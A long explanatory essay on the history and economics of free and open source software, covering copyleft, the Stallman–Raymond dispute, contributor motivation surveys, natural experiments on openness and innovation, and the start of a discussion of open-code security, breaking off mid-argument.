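The best-known copyleft licence is the *GNU General Public License* (1991), or GPL, from the Free Software Foundation, the charity that Stallman founded in 1985 to support GNU. According to its preamble, the GPL is intended to "guarantee your freedom to share and change free software".

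When a programmer improves GCC, GNU's compiler, the programmer's employer may want to sell the improved version as a closed product. The GNU Project tells such employers that the sale would be illegal, and reports that they usually release the improvement as free software rather than throw it away. It says this is why GNU has a C++ compiler. The GNU Project is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible, and it works even on employers who have no interest in users' freedom.

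The condition applies only to people who distribute the program. A company can change a GPL program, run it on its own servers and keep the changes private. For this reason the GNU Project also offers a stricter licence, the Affero GPL, for programs that people use over a network.

Stallman was a principled advocate, but he was sometimes more lenient where he thought it would help the cause. The licence for GNU's C library, a collection of basic functions that other programs need, lets closed programs use it. Every closed system already had such a library, so a stricter licence would only have discouraged people from using GNU's. However, he applied the stricter GPL to Readline, a library for editing typed commands, and the developers of at least one application made it free software so they could use Readline. Stallman calls the choice between the two licences a matter of strategy. He also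 used proprietary Unix to develop its replacement, and justified this by analogy with self-defence.

### Linux and the bazaar

By 1990 GNU had almost everything except a working kernel, the core program that manages the machine for all the others. The project had decided to build its kernel on Mach, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. It couldn't start until Mach was released as free software, and the design then proved very hard to debug. Torvalds wrote the Linux kernel in 1991 and made it free software under the GPL in 1992. Other people combined it with the GNU programs to make a complete system.

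Raymond (1999), in *The Revenge of the Hackers*, recalls his shock when he first saw Linux in late 1993. Eric Raymond, a programmer who had contributed to GNU in the 1980s, had assumed that amateurs could not produce a usable operating system of this kind. The usual reason for doubt was Brooks's law, the software engineer Fred Brooks's observation that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. If *N* programmers all have to coordinate, they form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten programmers form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. The work they can do grows in proportion to their number, while the opportunities for misunderstanding grow with roughly its square. Linux had thousands of contributors, so by this reasoning it should have been a mess.

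In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) offered an explanation. He compared the way most software was developed to building a cathedral, with a small group working in private and releasing the software only when it was nearly finished. Torvalds ran Linux more like a bazaar. He released new versions early and often, sometimes more than once a day, and treated his users as fellow developers.

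Brooks's arithmetic assumes that everyone has to talk to everyone else. In the projects Raymond described, most contributors dealt only with a small core group, typically of one to three people. In a project with three core developers and 300 outside contributors, there would be 45,753 pairs if everyone had to coordinate with everyone else. If each outsider reports to one core developer, and the core developers talk among themselves, the project needs only 303 links. Raymond therefore did not think that Linux had overturned Brooks's law. The core developers still all have to coordinate with one another, but there are few of them.

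This arrangement suits debugging because people can look for bugs separately. Raymond called this idea Linus's law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." More fully, he claimed that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly identify almost every problem and someone will find the fix obvious. Torvalds added that these are often different people, and that finding the problem is harder.

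An invented example shows why having many testers might help. Suppose each tester has a 1 per cent chance of finding a particular bug, independently of the others. One tester will probably miss it, but the chance that at least one of 300 finds it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Access to the source code helps further, because a tester who can read it may report the faulty line, while an ordinary user can describe only the symptoms. This assumes that people actually look for bugs and look in different places. Researchers later tested the law on security flaws.

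Raymond tried the method on fetchmail, a program for collecting email. He released a new version at least every ten days or so, added everyone who wrote to him about the program to a mailing list, and asked the list about design decisions. The list grew to almost 300 people. They sent him good bug reports, often with fixes, and one contributor suggested the program's most important feature.

This was a useful demonstration but a weak test, because Raymond had no comparison project and was an experienced programmer who wanted the method to succeed. His argument from Linux also relied on a single remarkable case. He conceded that a bazaar cannot start a project, since contributors need a program they can already run, and that Linux took its design from Unix. He also thought Linux needed cheap internet access and a leader who could attract volunteers.

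Raymond nevertheless suggested that open source might triumph "not because cooperation is morally right" but because no closed developer could put as much skilled time into a problem. He added that neither he nor Torvalds thought it was morally wrong to keep software closed.

### The change of name in 1998

Netscape gave Raymond's theory its first big commercial trial. The company was losing the browser market to Microsoft, which gave its browser away with Windows. Netscape feared that Microsoft would then change the web's open standards so that only Microsoft's servers worked properly with them, which would threaten Netscape's more valuable server business.

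Kelty recounts that engineers at Netscape had been arguing for releasing the browser's source code but could show only that it was efficient engineering. Frank Hecker, a sales manager, wrote the business case, arguing that Netscape had already grown by giving away the browser and could try the same with the source. The company announced the release on 22 January 1998, and its chief executive cited Raymond's work as an inspiration.

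Raymond saw an opportunity, but he also thought that if Netscape failed, people would blame the programmers whose methods it had adopted and ignore them for another decade. On 3 February he and several others met in Mountain View, California, and decided they needed a marketing campaign. They thought the term "free software" had done great damage because it was ambiguous about price and managers associated it with communism and hostility to intellectual property. Raymond accepted that these associations were unfair to Stallman's foundation, but thought its actual position no longer mattered. The group chose "open source" instead and set out to replace the old associations with stories of "higher reliability and lower cost and better features".

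They planned to take the campaign straight to chief executives, because engineers had spent years trying to persuade their bosses to use Unix, with little success. It would focus on the Fortune 500, America's largest companies, and on the newspapers and magazines their executives read, with Linux as the main example. Six days after the meeting, Raymond replaced "free software" with "open source" in his own essay. A gathering of leading developers then adopted the new term. Raymond dates the gathering to 7 March and Kelty to April, and Kelty notes that the organisers did not invite Stallman. In July the database companies Oracle and Informix announced versions of their products for Linux, and other software companies followed.

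Netscape's project, called Mozilla, went badly at first. Netscape had promised to harness "the creative power of thousands of programmers", but most contributors were still Netscape employees. Jamie Zawinski, who had helped to set up the project, resigned in April 1999. He complained that the code was too large and tangled for newcomers to make small changes, and that Netscape had never released the source of a browser that actually worked. He still believed in open source, but warned that it was not "magic pixie dust" that could rescue a dying project. Firefox, a browser based on the Mozilla code, began to gain users in 2004, too late to help Netscape.

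Raymond wrote that once Oracle and Informix had joined, the campaign could have survived even Mozilla's failure. Large companies evidently did not wait to see whether Mozilla, the best-known commercial trial of open source, would succeed. They had better evidence in Linux and the Apache web server, which already worked well, but they were also responding to the campaign.

That campaign's organisers chose to talk to businesses about cost and reliability and to leave out freedom. Companies that later gave cost and reliability as their reasons may well have been sincere. But their answers are poor evidence about whether ideals had helped to create the software, because the people promoting it had decided not to mention those ideals.

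### Stallman's reply

Stallman accepted that the two names describe almost the same programs and that the two camps often work together. In an article for *Communications of the ACM*, he wrote, "Open source is a development methodology; free software is a social movement." He also granted that the open source campaign had persuaded many businesses to use free software and even to write it.

Stallman worried that practical arguments gave users no reason to stay with free software. Someone who chose Linux because it was reliable and cheap should, by the same reasoning, switch to a closed product that is more reliable or costs less. He expected companies to make such offers sooner or later, sometimes at no charge. Only people who valued freedom for its own sake would refuse, and a campaign that never mentioned freedom would produce few of them. He thought the effects were already visible, because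 nearly all versions of the GNU/Linux system included some proprietary software, and their distributors presented it as an advantage.

Some evidence about developers supports this. *Motivation, Governance, and the Viability of Hybrid Forms in Open Source Software*, a study of two developer communities, found that people first joined because they needed improvements to the software, and most left once they had them. But they left because their needs were met, not because they preferred a closed rival. Practical users can also have good reasons to stay. Someone who fears lock-in may refuse a better closed product today because its owner could raise the price tomorrow. Stallman's prediction best fits users who compare only present quality and cost.

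His other argument is that reliability benefits users only when a program serves them. Some programs are designed to restrict users, such as those that control how people may watch a film they have bought. Stallman notes that some open source supporters proposed developing this kind of software in the open. He argues that if their method made it more reliable, as promised, the restrictions would be harder to escape and users would be worse off.

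The argument is convincing for software whose main purpose is to control its users. It is less convincing for a closed word processor, which may limit what people can do with the program but also helps them write. Stallman extends the argument to such programs by claiming that software serves its users only if it respects their freedom. Raymond would reject that premise, and the greater reliability of a word processor does not by itself support it.

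Kelty doubts that the quarrel changed much in practice. Both sides used the same tools and licences and organised their projects in the same way, whatever their stated reasons. This seems broadly right for writing software, but less so for the devices that run it. Some manufacturers publish the source code of a product's Linux version but design the hardware to reject any version they have not approved. Users may change the code but cannot run the result on the device they bought. Stallman's foundation wrote version 3 of the GPL to prohibit this, whereas Linux stayed with version 2. Stallman says many Android products now restrict their users in this way. An open source advocate can point out that others can still improve the code, but the freedom that matters to Stallman is the owner's freedom to run a changed version on the device.

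### Most projects had no crowd

Hill challenges the practical case for open source on practical grounds. In its mission statement, the Open Source Initiative promised better quality and higher reliability through "distributed peer review". Hill's SourceForge figures, a median of one contributor per project and only five at the ninety-fifth percentile, are hard to reconcile with that promise. He adds that many of these projects were not abandoned experiments, and that most of those with several successful releases and frequent downloads were also largely the work of one person.

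These figures are consistent with Linus's law, which applies only where there are enough eyeballs, but they show that this condition is rarely met. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of finding a bug, as in the earlier example, five people would find it only about 5 per cent of the time. Users who don't contribute code can also report bugs, so counting contributors understates the number of testers. But a small project with few users would get little help from them.

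An open source advocate could answer that the median project is the wrong one to look at. Businesses were choosing Linux and Apache, which did have many contributors, and the existence of unused programs does not make Linux any worse. This is a good answer for a company deciding whether to adopt Linux, but it gives much less reason to expect that publishing the source of a new program will attract many contributors. Netscape did not attract them even with a famous program. Hill says that free software advocates can admit that a program is unreliable and try to improve it, because they never claimed that its value depended on being better.

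### Did the ideals make a difference?

Raymond wrote that every good program starts with a developer's "personal itch", a need of their own. Stallman replies that this does not describe GNU, whose programmers wrote a C library, a command interpreter and many other tools because a complete free system needed them. The Free Software Foundation paid staff to write some of these. Torvalds then used GNU's compiler to build the Linux kernel, which quickly became part of a usable system because most of the other parts already existed.

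It is harder to know what would have happened without GNU. Stallman adopted the X Window System and TeX, a typesetting program, which other people had written and shared for their own purposes. Some of them might eventually have produced a free compiler too. Despite its conviction, the movement did not produce a usable kernel of its own. According to a biography published by O'Reilly, Stallman largely ignored Linux until 1993. Linus Torvalds, who wrote the Linux kernel, said that people should do this work because it was fun.

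A dispute over desktop software shows more clearly how ideals changed what people built. In the late 1990s a popular free desktop called KDE depended on Qt, a library that was not free. Some distributors included KDE anyway because it gave their customers a better product. Stallman's project objected and in 1997 started GNOME, an alternative desktop whose main purpose was to avoid Qt, with support from the company Red Hat. KDE already worked, so the case for GNOME at the start was mostly one of principle. Other programmers began a free replacement for Qt itself. In November 1998 Qt's developers announced a freer licence, and in 2000 they released it under the GPL. Stallman thinks the pressure helped, though he admits he can't be sure.

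The copyleft licence was written for moral reasons, but it may also have made it safer for competing companies to work on shared software. A company that improved Linux and sold the result had to share the source with its customers, who could pass it on to anyone. This gave its rivals some assurance that nobody could take their joint work and sell a closed version, as the Unix manufacturers had done in the 1980s. Copyleft was not necessary for a successful shared project, since companies also cooperated on Apache, whose permissive licence allows closed versions. But it may have mattered more for an operating system that many competing manufacturers wanted to adapt.

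Company money helped both projects grow. IBM began building products on Apache in 1998, and in 2000 it promised to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001. When VA Linux, which sold computers with Linux installed, went public in December 1999, its share price rose by 700 per cent in a day. By then Linux had existed for eight years and GNU for almost sixteen, so these investments better explain why the work expanded than why it began.

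The best early evidence about individual developers comes from *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (Lakhani and Wolf, 2005), which surveyed people working on SourceForge projects in October 2001 and April 2002. The survey excluded projects that were still being planned or had only one developer. About a third of the roughly 2,100 people invited by email replied, giving 684 usable responses from 287 projects. Each person could choose up to three reasons for contributing to a particular project.

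| Reason for contributing | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| The code is intellectually stimulating to write | 44.9% |
| To improve programming skills | 41.3% |
| Need the software for work | 33.8% |
| Believe that source code should be open | 33.1% |
| Need the software outside work | 29.7% |
| Feel obliged to contribute because they use such software | 28.6% |
| Like working with the team | 20.3% |
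| To enhance professional status | 17.5% |
| Dislike proprietary software and want to defeat it | 11.3% |
| To enhance reputation among other developers | 11.0% |

Lakhani and Wolf found that 58.7 per cent of people had chosen at least one of the two kinds of need. Practical needs and enjoyment clearly mattered more than hostility to closed software. But about as many people said that code should be open as said that they needed it for work. Some of those who said it should be open may have meant that open code turns out better, which would be a practical reason. The sense of obligation is easier to classify as moral, because it is a duty to give something back.

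Lakhani and Wolf also grouped people by their combinations of reasons. One group made up 19 per cent of the sample. Of its members, 83 per cent felt an obligation to contribute and 64 per cent believed that code should be open. The other groups were mainly interested in learning and enjoyment, or needed the software themselves.

About 40 per cent of the sample counted as paid contributors, though only 13 per cent received money directly for the project. The other paid contributors had supervisors who knew that they worked on it during office hours. Paid contributors spent an average of 17.7 hours a week on all such projects, compared with 11.7 for volunteers, so they supplied about half of the total hours. Employers were paying for a lot of the work, but they were often paying people who believed in it. Among paid contributors, 30.6 per cent chose the belief that code should be open, compared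 with 34.8 per cent of volunteers, and the difference was not statistically significant.

But the belief that code should be open did not significantly predict how many hours people spent on the project. Lakhani and Wolf found that feeling creative had the largest positive effect on hours, followed by being paid and liking the team. Their model explained only 18 per cent of the variation in hours, and it cannot show whether the believers would have joined at all without their belief.

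The survey took place almost two decades after Stallman resigned from MIT and covered only projects that had already attracted more than one developer. So it tells us little about why people wrote GNU's tools in the 1980s, when there was much less money in free software. Its findings also may no longer hold. *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021), a survey of 242 contributors, notes that researchers still relied on studies from the early 2000s to understand contributors' motives, although companies had since become much more involved and open source had become a career.

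## Economists measure the effect of openness on innovation (2000 to 2025)

Economists in the late 1990s found open source software hard to explain, because anyone who can copy a program for free would rather wait for someone else to write it. In *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2000) asked why thousands of excellent programmers gave their time to a "public good", which benefits people whether or not they help pay for it. They doubted that altruism fully explained it, because many of the beneficiaries were well-off individuals or Fortune 500 companies, and altruism had not played a major part in other industries.

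Their explanation is based on what a programmer gains and how much time the work takes. Some of the gain is immediate, as when a system administrator fixes a fault that was causing trouble at work. The rest comes later, as reputation. Anyone can look at open code and see who wrote each part, whether it works and how hard the problem was, but future employers and investors can't see this in a closed product. The founders of Sun, Netscape and Red Hat had all shown their talent in open source before they raised money. If reputation matters this much, programmers should prefer work that other programmers will notice, such as operating systems, and neglect manuals and easy-to-use interfaces. Open source software did have roughly these strengths and weaknesses at the time.

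Companies have a different reason to pay, because releasing code can help them sell a related product. In the published version of the paper, Lerner and Tirole (2002) compare this to giving away a razor in order to sell blades. Hewlett-Packard released a programming tool that helped volunteers make Linux run on its processors, and it could then sell related consulting. Such a release makes sense if it raises profits on the second product by more than the company loses on the first.

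Sharing the cost is harder. Suppose an improvement to Linux would cost $1 million and be worth $300,000 to each of ten companies. Together they would gain $3 million, but none would pay for it alone. Lerner and Tirole therefore expected company support to stay limited unless the beneficiaries formed a consortium. Companies have since formed several, including the Linux Foundation, which now supports many shared projects besides Linux.

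### Why a simple comparison misleads

These arguments explain why people might contribute to open projects, but they don't show that openness leads to more invention. Testing this by comparing open projects with closed ones introduces selection bias, because owners choose which projects to open, and those projects differ from the rest even before they are opened.

Lerner and Tirole noticed that a company is most tempted to release its code when it is too small to compete or so far behind that it is about to disappear from the market. Netscape, for example, was losing to Microsoft when it released its browser's code. If such programs do badly afterwards, the cause may be the company's weakness rather than the release. Case studies tend to overstate the benefits of openness, because people write about projects that succeeded. Lerner and Tirole drew on Apache, Linux, Perl (a programming language)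 and Sendmail (a program that routes email), and warned that these were a small sample of successes.

Even a famous project's success can be hard to measure. In April 1996, surveys of publicly visible websites found Apache running on 31 per cent of them. That summer, another survey, which also counted servers behind company firewalls, found that all open source server programs had a combined share of 7 per cent.

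A better test needs an event that opened some things and left similar things closed, for reasons unrelated to how promising they were. Economists call this a natural experiment. They usually subtract the change in the closed group from the change in the opened group, a method known as difference-in-differences.

In an example with invented numbers, later patents cite a group of patents 2.0 times a year before they are opened and 1.8 times a year afterwards. Citations to similar patents that stayed closed fall from 2.0 to 1.5 over the same period, because patents attract fewer citations as they age. The opened patents would probably have fallen to 1.5 as well, so the estimated gain from opening them is 0.3 citations a year, or 20 per cent. Comparing the opened patents only with their own earlier citations would make openness look harmful. The estimate assumes that the two groups would have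 followed the same path if nothing had been opened. Researchers can check whether they did so before the event, but they can't observe what would have happened after it.

### The Bell patents

One such event came in 1956, when a settlement with the US government required the Bell System, the country's telephone monopoly, to license all its existing patents without royalties and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. The government had sued Bell in 1949 for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment, and wanted to split off Western Electric, Bell's manufacturing arm. The Defense Department considered Bell vital to national defence and lobbied against a break-up, and the settlement left the company whole.

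The 1956 settlement freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all unexpired US patents. Most came from Bell Labs, whose researchers had invented the transistor and the solar cell. A patent publishes an invention while forbidding others to use it, so outsiders could already inspect what Bell had patented, and the settlement gave them the right to use it.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. The version published in 2020 describes the comparison group as exactly matched patents from other owners. Citations to the Bell patents rose by 17 per cent in the first five years, or about 1,000 citations in total. By a rough calculation, other companies' extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money.

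Start-ups and individual inventors increased their follow-on work by 32 per cent, while large, older companies increased theirs by about 6 per cent. Watzinger and colleagues think large companies could already negotiate licences with Bell, but small ones often could not. If so, free licensing mainly helped those the patents had kept out.

However, there was no increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, which had over 90 per cent of the market, and refused to connect telephones from other manufacturers. A rival could now use Bell's patents for free but would have had almost nobody to sell to. This was a large exception, because about 42 per cent of the patents concerned telecommunications.

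Bell did less follow-on work on its patents after the settlement, but the decline was smaller than the increase at other companies. Watzinger and colleagues suggest that Bell had little reason to cut back further because regulators set its profits as a return on its investment. A company that depended on licence fees might have reacted more strongly. The settlement also kept Bell out of other industries, which may have encouraged start-ups there as much as the free licences did.

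Citations are an imperfect measure because they miss unpatented inventions, and a patent may cite an earlier one that contributed little to it. Watzinger and colleagues also found that the total number of new patents rose by 25 per cent in fields where Bell's patents had become free, compared with similar fields where none had. Their 17 per cent increase in citations falls within the 10 to 20 per cent range that earlier studies found for biotechnology and chemistry. A study of patents that courts had struck down found a larger increase of 50 per cent, but people go to court mainly over valuable patents.

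### Mice and genes

Medical researchers depend on mice whose genes other scientists have altered, for example to cause a particular disease. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont held rights over some of these mice and restricted what academics could do with them. Late in the decade, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, signed agreements that made those mice cheaper and easier for academics to use. The agreements did not cover other engineered mice.

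Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, linked each mouse to a scientific paper and compared later research using the two groups of mice before and after the agreements. Research on the newly accessible mice increased significantly. Most of the increase came from scientists exploring a wider range of questions, and many of these scientists had not worked with the mice before.

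The published version of *Of Mice and Academics* found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice after the agreements. This is useful evidence against the usual defence of restrictions, which is that people will create less if they cannot control what they have created. But the scientists who make such mice work mostly for publications, jobs and grants, which they still received after the agreements. The result is weaker evidence about a company that pays for its research by selling access to it.

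The race to read the human genome around 2000 provided another test. A publicly funded project immediately put each gene it read in the public domain. A competing company, Celera, sold access to its data and restricted how customers could use them. Celera's control over a gene ended once the public project had read the same gene, and by the end of 2003 all the genes were in the public domain.

The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* reports that the economist Heidi Williams examined about 28,000 genes, of which the company Celera had held 6 per cent for a time. She counted the scientific papers about each gene and the diagnostic tests based on it. Her paper *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent. The gap persisted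 after the restrictions ended. Scientists who start on one gene accumulate knowledge and tools for studying it, so a delay of a year or two may have kept them working on other genes for much longer.

Williams then studied gene patents with Bhaven Sampat and reached a different result. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), they used records of successful and unsuccessful patent applications and matched the gene sequences in each to later research and commercial investment. They found direct evidence of selection bias. Patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before they were patented. Inventors had patented the genes that researchers already wanted to study, so a simple comparison would show scientists working more on patented genes and might wrongly suggest that patents encourage research.

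Sampat and Williams dealt with this in two ways. They compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, since applicants had thought both worth patenting. They also used differences between patent examiners, some of whom grant patents more readily than others (Ouellette 2015, *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*). If applications reach lenient or strict examiners largely by chance, one of two similar genes can be patented and the other not, for reasons unrelated to their value. Both methods indicated that, on average, gene patents had no quantitatively important effect on later innovation.

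Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014) notes that earlier studies had suggested patents and similar restrictions might reduce follow-on work by 30 per cent or more, though most of those studies had counted citations rather than later inventions.

The two results on genes are compatible, because Celera's contracts and gene patents restricted different things. A patent application describes the gene, so scientists could read the sequence whether or not the application succeeded. Scientists could see Celera's data only if they accepted its terms. Celera therefore restricted inspecting the genes as well as using them, which may be why its restrictions did more damage. Neither result shows the effect of intellectual property in general.

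### Access and control

In all these cases people gained access to something. Owners can also give up control over how a technology develops. *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (Boudreau, 2010) separated granting access from giving up control in a study of 21 systems for handheld computers, the predecessors of smartphones, between 1990 and 2004. Some owners let other companies build devices for their operating system but kept control of it. Others also gave up some of that control.

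Giving other companies access to a platform sped up the development of new devices by as much as five times, depending on how much access the owner gave and how. Giving up control of the platform had a further positive effect, about a tenth as large. Most of the benefit therefore came from access, which an owner could grant while still running the platform. However, owners chose when to open their systems, so selection bias remains a concern. A count of new devices also doesn't measure their quality.

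Control may even help with some inventions. In the related paper *Does Opening a Platform Stimulate Innovation?*, Boudreau found that tight, integrated control helped innovations that affected a whole handheld system. A new keyboard only has to plug into the existing system, but a new processor may require simultaneous changes to the operating system, the device and the applications, which are easier to make if one company directs the work.

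PyTorch allows a cleaner test of the effect of control, because control changed while access stayed the same. It is software for building and training neural networks, and almost 70 per cent of machine learning papers that come with code use it. Meta released it under a permissive licence in 2017 and transferred it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation in September 2022. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) named a governing board with members from AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anyone could use and change the code before and after the transfer, but Meta could no longer set its direction alone.

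In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) expected this to matter most to chip makers. A chip maker has to write code that makes PyTorch run well on its processors, and that code is of little use for anything else. If Meta later dropped support for those processors, the chip maker would lose its investment. Economists call this risk "hold-up", and fear of it can stop a company from investing. A company that builds applications with PyTorch faces less risk, since it relies on functions that all users share and can always keep its copy of the code.

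Yue and Nagle followed 4,138 PyTorch contributors from April 2020 to September 2023 and worked out where they were employed, mainly from email addresses and online profiles. They then compared chip makers with other outside companies. The timing made this difficult, because OpenAI released ChatGPT soon after the transfer and demand for AI chips rose sharply. Chip makers might have worked more on PyTorch for that reason alone. So Yue and Nagle made the same comparison for TensorFlow, a rival product that Google continued to control. Their estimates imply the following shares of contributors who were active in an average month:

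| Contributors' employer | Before April 2022 | From October 2022 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers, PyTorch | 10% | 20% | +9.7 |
| Other outside companies, PyTorch | 12% | 10% | −1.9 |
| Chip makers, TensorFlow | 18% | 14% | −3.5 |
| Other outside companies, TensorFlow | 9% | 4% | −5.3 |

Chip makers gained 11.6 points relative to other companies on PyTorch but only 1.8 points on TensorFlow, although ChatGPT had raised demand for chips there too. The 9.8-point difference is the estimated effect of the transfer on chip makers.

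Participation by PyTorch's chip makers roughly doubled after the transfer. Yue and Nagle understate the rise as 47 per cent because they divided it by the level after the transfer instead of the level before. They also report a rise of about 25 per cent for all outside companies together, which becomes about 35 per cent when measured against the earlier level. The rise for all companies was statistically significant during the six months before the announcement, when some companies already knew about the plan, but not afterwards.

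PyTorch as a whole gained very little. Meta's employees had written over 70 per cent of the changes to the code, and they became less active after the transfer, which offset most of the increase in outside contributions. Yue and Nagle see this as a predictable downside, because a company that gives up control has less reason to invest. They are cautious about saying the transfer caused the decline, since Meta may have given up control because it already planned to do less.

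Nvidia, the leading chip maker, also did less work on PyTorch. It had contributed for years, and its chips were so widely used that Meta was unlikely to drop support for them. A seat on the board does not explain who contributed more either, because the increase came mainly from chip makers that were not among the founding members.

The study has other limits. The transfer affected every PyTorch contributor at once, so no group was entirely unaffected. As late as 2024, only Meta employees could give final approval to code changes, so Meta kept some practical control. Nagle's laboratory also receives money from the Linux Foundation, although the foundation had no part in the study's design or analysis.

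Other companies have given up control of AI software for similar reasons. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 43 projects that companies had donated to the Linux Foundation and found that the companies hoped to attract outside contributors, reduce development costs and influence industry standards. Presumably they donated projects where they expected these benefits, so a company forced to give up control might see different results.

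### Sharing unfinished work

Natural experiments leave some doubt about whether the groups they compare were alike. Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani avoided this problem by running a computational biology programming contest with Harvard Medical School and assigning people to open and closed conditions themselves. According to Joho the Blog's notes on a 2014 talk by Lakhani, the contest ran for two weeks on TopCoder, a website for programming competitions, with $6,000 in prizes. Software scored each entry automatically. The organisers matched people by skill and divided them at random between different disclosure rules, so the groups should have differed only in those rules.

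The study mainly compared disclosing solutions during the contest with disclosing them only at the end. Disclosure during the contest lets contestants save work by copying the best ideas in rivals' solutions. But it also gives them less reason to put effort into finding new ideas, because rivals can copy those too.

*Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2013) reports on 733 participants. Fewer people took part under open disclosure than when solutions stayed secret until the end, and they put in less effort, but their average results were better. They concentrated on approaches that were already working well, while participants working under secrecy tried a wider variety but spent much of their time on inferior ones.

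In *'Open' Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) present this as a trade-off between reuse and incentives. Early disclosure probably works better when people already know a good approach and need to improve it, while secrecy until the end may work better when nobody has a workable solution, because searching widely is then more valuable. The experiment was much simpler than most research, since it lasted two weeks, covered one problem and gave every entry a score. Scientists working on an unsolved problem usually have no such score for comparing approaches.

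Opening a tool can broaden research even where publishing early answers would narrow it. This is why the contest's results only seem to contradict the research on mice, where openness led people to explore more widely. The mice were tools, and a scientist with easier access to one could use it to study a question that nobody had asked before. The contestants were looking at one another's answers, and an answer with a high score encourages everyone to follow it.

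### What the $8.8 trillion estimate measures

*The Value of Open Source Software*, a working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, is the source of the best-known figure for the benefits of openness. Its main estimates, quoted by Willison (2025), are that the widely used open source software in the study would cost $4.15 billion to replace but is worth $8.8 trillion to its users, and that without it companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now.

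Both estimates start from the cost of paying programmers to write the same code again. As Nagle explains in a summary quoted in *Questioning the Value of Open Source Software*, the lower one assumes the packages have disappeared and society rewrites each one once. The higher one assumes open source does not exist and every company has to rewrite every package it uses. If a package would cost $100,000 to write and 10,000 companies use it, it adds $100,000 to the lower estimate and $1 billion to the higher one. The actual totals differ by a factor of about 2,100, so most of the $8.8 trillion comes from counting the same code many times.

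That may be reasonable for some purposes, since each of those companies uses the code. But if open source did not exist, 10,000 companies would not each write the same program. Some would buy it from a supplier that could spread the cost over many customers, others would share the work, and a few would do without. The $8.8 trillion therefore better represents the cost of an extreme alternative than the amount users would lose. The figure is also very uncertain. *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2024) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. The Linux Foundation sponsored the research.

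Even a perfect estimate of replacement value would not show that openness caused innovation. A closed program given away for free would get the same value if it had as much code and as many users. A low price, good design or an early start could each have attracted those users. The method also does not show how many new inventions people built on the software, or whether someone would have written an equally good closed version. To answer those questions, researchers would need a comparison like those in the studies of Bell or Celera.

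The estimate is more informative about Lerner and Tirole's puzzle. About 3,000 programmers produced over 93 per cent of the value on the lower measure and 96 per cent on the higher one. The software that companies depend on most comes from a small group, and most of its users pay nothing towards it. This fits Hill's finding that most free software projects had very few contributors, and it suggests the problem of sharing costs remains.

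### When openness led to more invention

Openness increased follow-on work when it removed a restriction that had been stopping people. Small companies that could not negotiate with Bell benefited far more than large ones. Gene patents seem to have stopped hardly anyone, so removing them would probably have achieved little. A developer can therefore judge whether opening something will help by asking who cannot use it now and what else they lack.

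Free patents were of little use to telephone equipment manufacturers because the only large buyer was also their competitor. The same problem can arise when a company publishes its code but controls the app store, chips or data that others need. The chip makers that worked with PyTorch already had the code and a market, but they were afraid of losing their investment. A change in who controlled PyTorch made a difference that more access could not have made.

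The effect of openness also depends on whether people can work separately. Outside companies can design many new devices for one operating system at the same time, but they are less able to redesign the whole system. Raymond made a similar point about Linux, where a small core group coordinated the work of many contributors.

The evidence is weakest on how openness affects future inventions. Bell had already made the inventions that the government opened in 1956, so opening them could not reduce the effort that had gone into them. A rule that all future inventions must be free could reduce effort, because companies would know about it before deciding how much to spend. The mouse study tested for such an effect and found none, but it covered academics who did not depend on selling their mice. Meta reduced its work on PyTorch when it gave up control, and contestants made less effort when rivals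 could copy them. A company that makes its money from what it opens has more to lose than Bell, Meta or the scientists did, and these studies offer little evidence about what it would do.

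## Whether open code is safer (2002 to 2026)

Opponents of open source used to warn that publishing a program's code would show attackers how to break into it. David Siegel, the investor whom Stallman won over in the 1980s, writes in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years* (2026) that openness "won that argument decisively." He argues that transparency lets developers around the world find and fix problems, while secrecy helps only as long as nobody looks hard.

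Cryptographers have held a similar view since the nineteenth century. They assume that the enemy knows how a cipher works, so its security has to depend on a secret key. The rule is sensible for designers because outsiders usually work out a system's design eventually. But it doesn't follow that publishing code makes a system safer. Attackers can read the code too, so publishing it improves security only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

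### Anderson's result

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, showed that under ideal conditions, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally, so its security does not change.

Anderson started from research on how software becomes more reliable as people find and fix its bugs. Testers find the most obvious bugs first. After ten minutes they may find a bug that causes a failure every ten minutes on average, and after about half an hour one that causes a failure every 42 minutes. After a million hours they should have found nearly all the bugs that appear more often than once in a million hours.

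If a bug shows up at an average rate of *E* per hour, the chance that it is still hidden after *t* hours of testing is e⁻ᴱᵗ. Adding up the rates of all the remaining bugs gives an overall failure rate of about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing time therefore roughly halves the failure rate.

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use, and attackers have to search for it much as testers do. Taking *K* as 1 for simplicity, the argument runs as follows:

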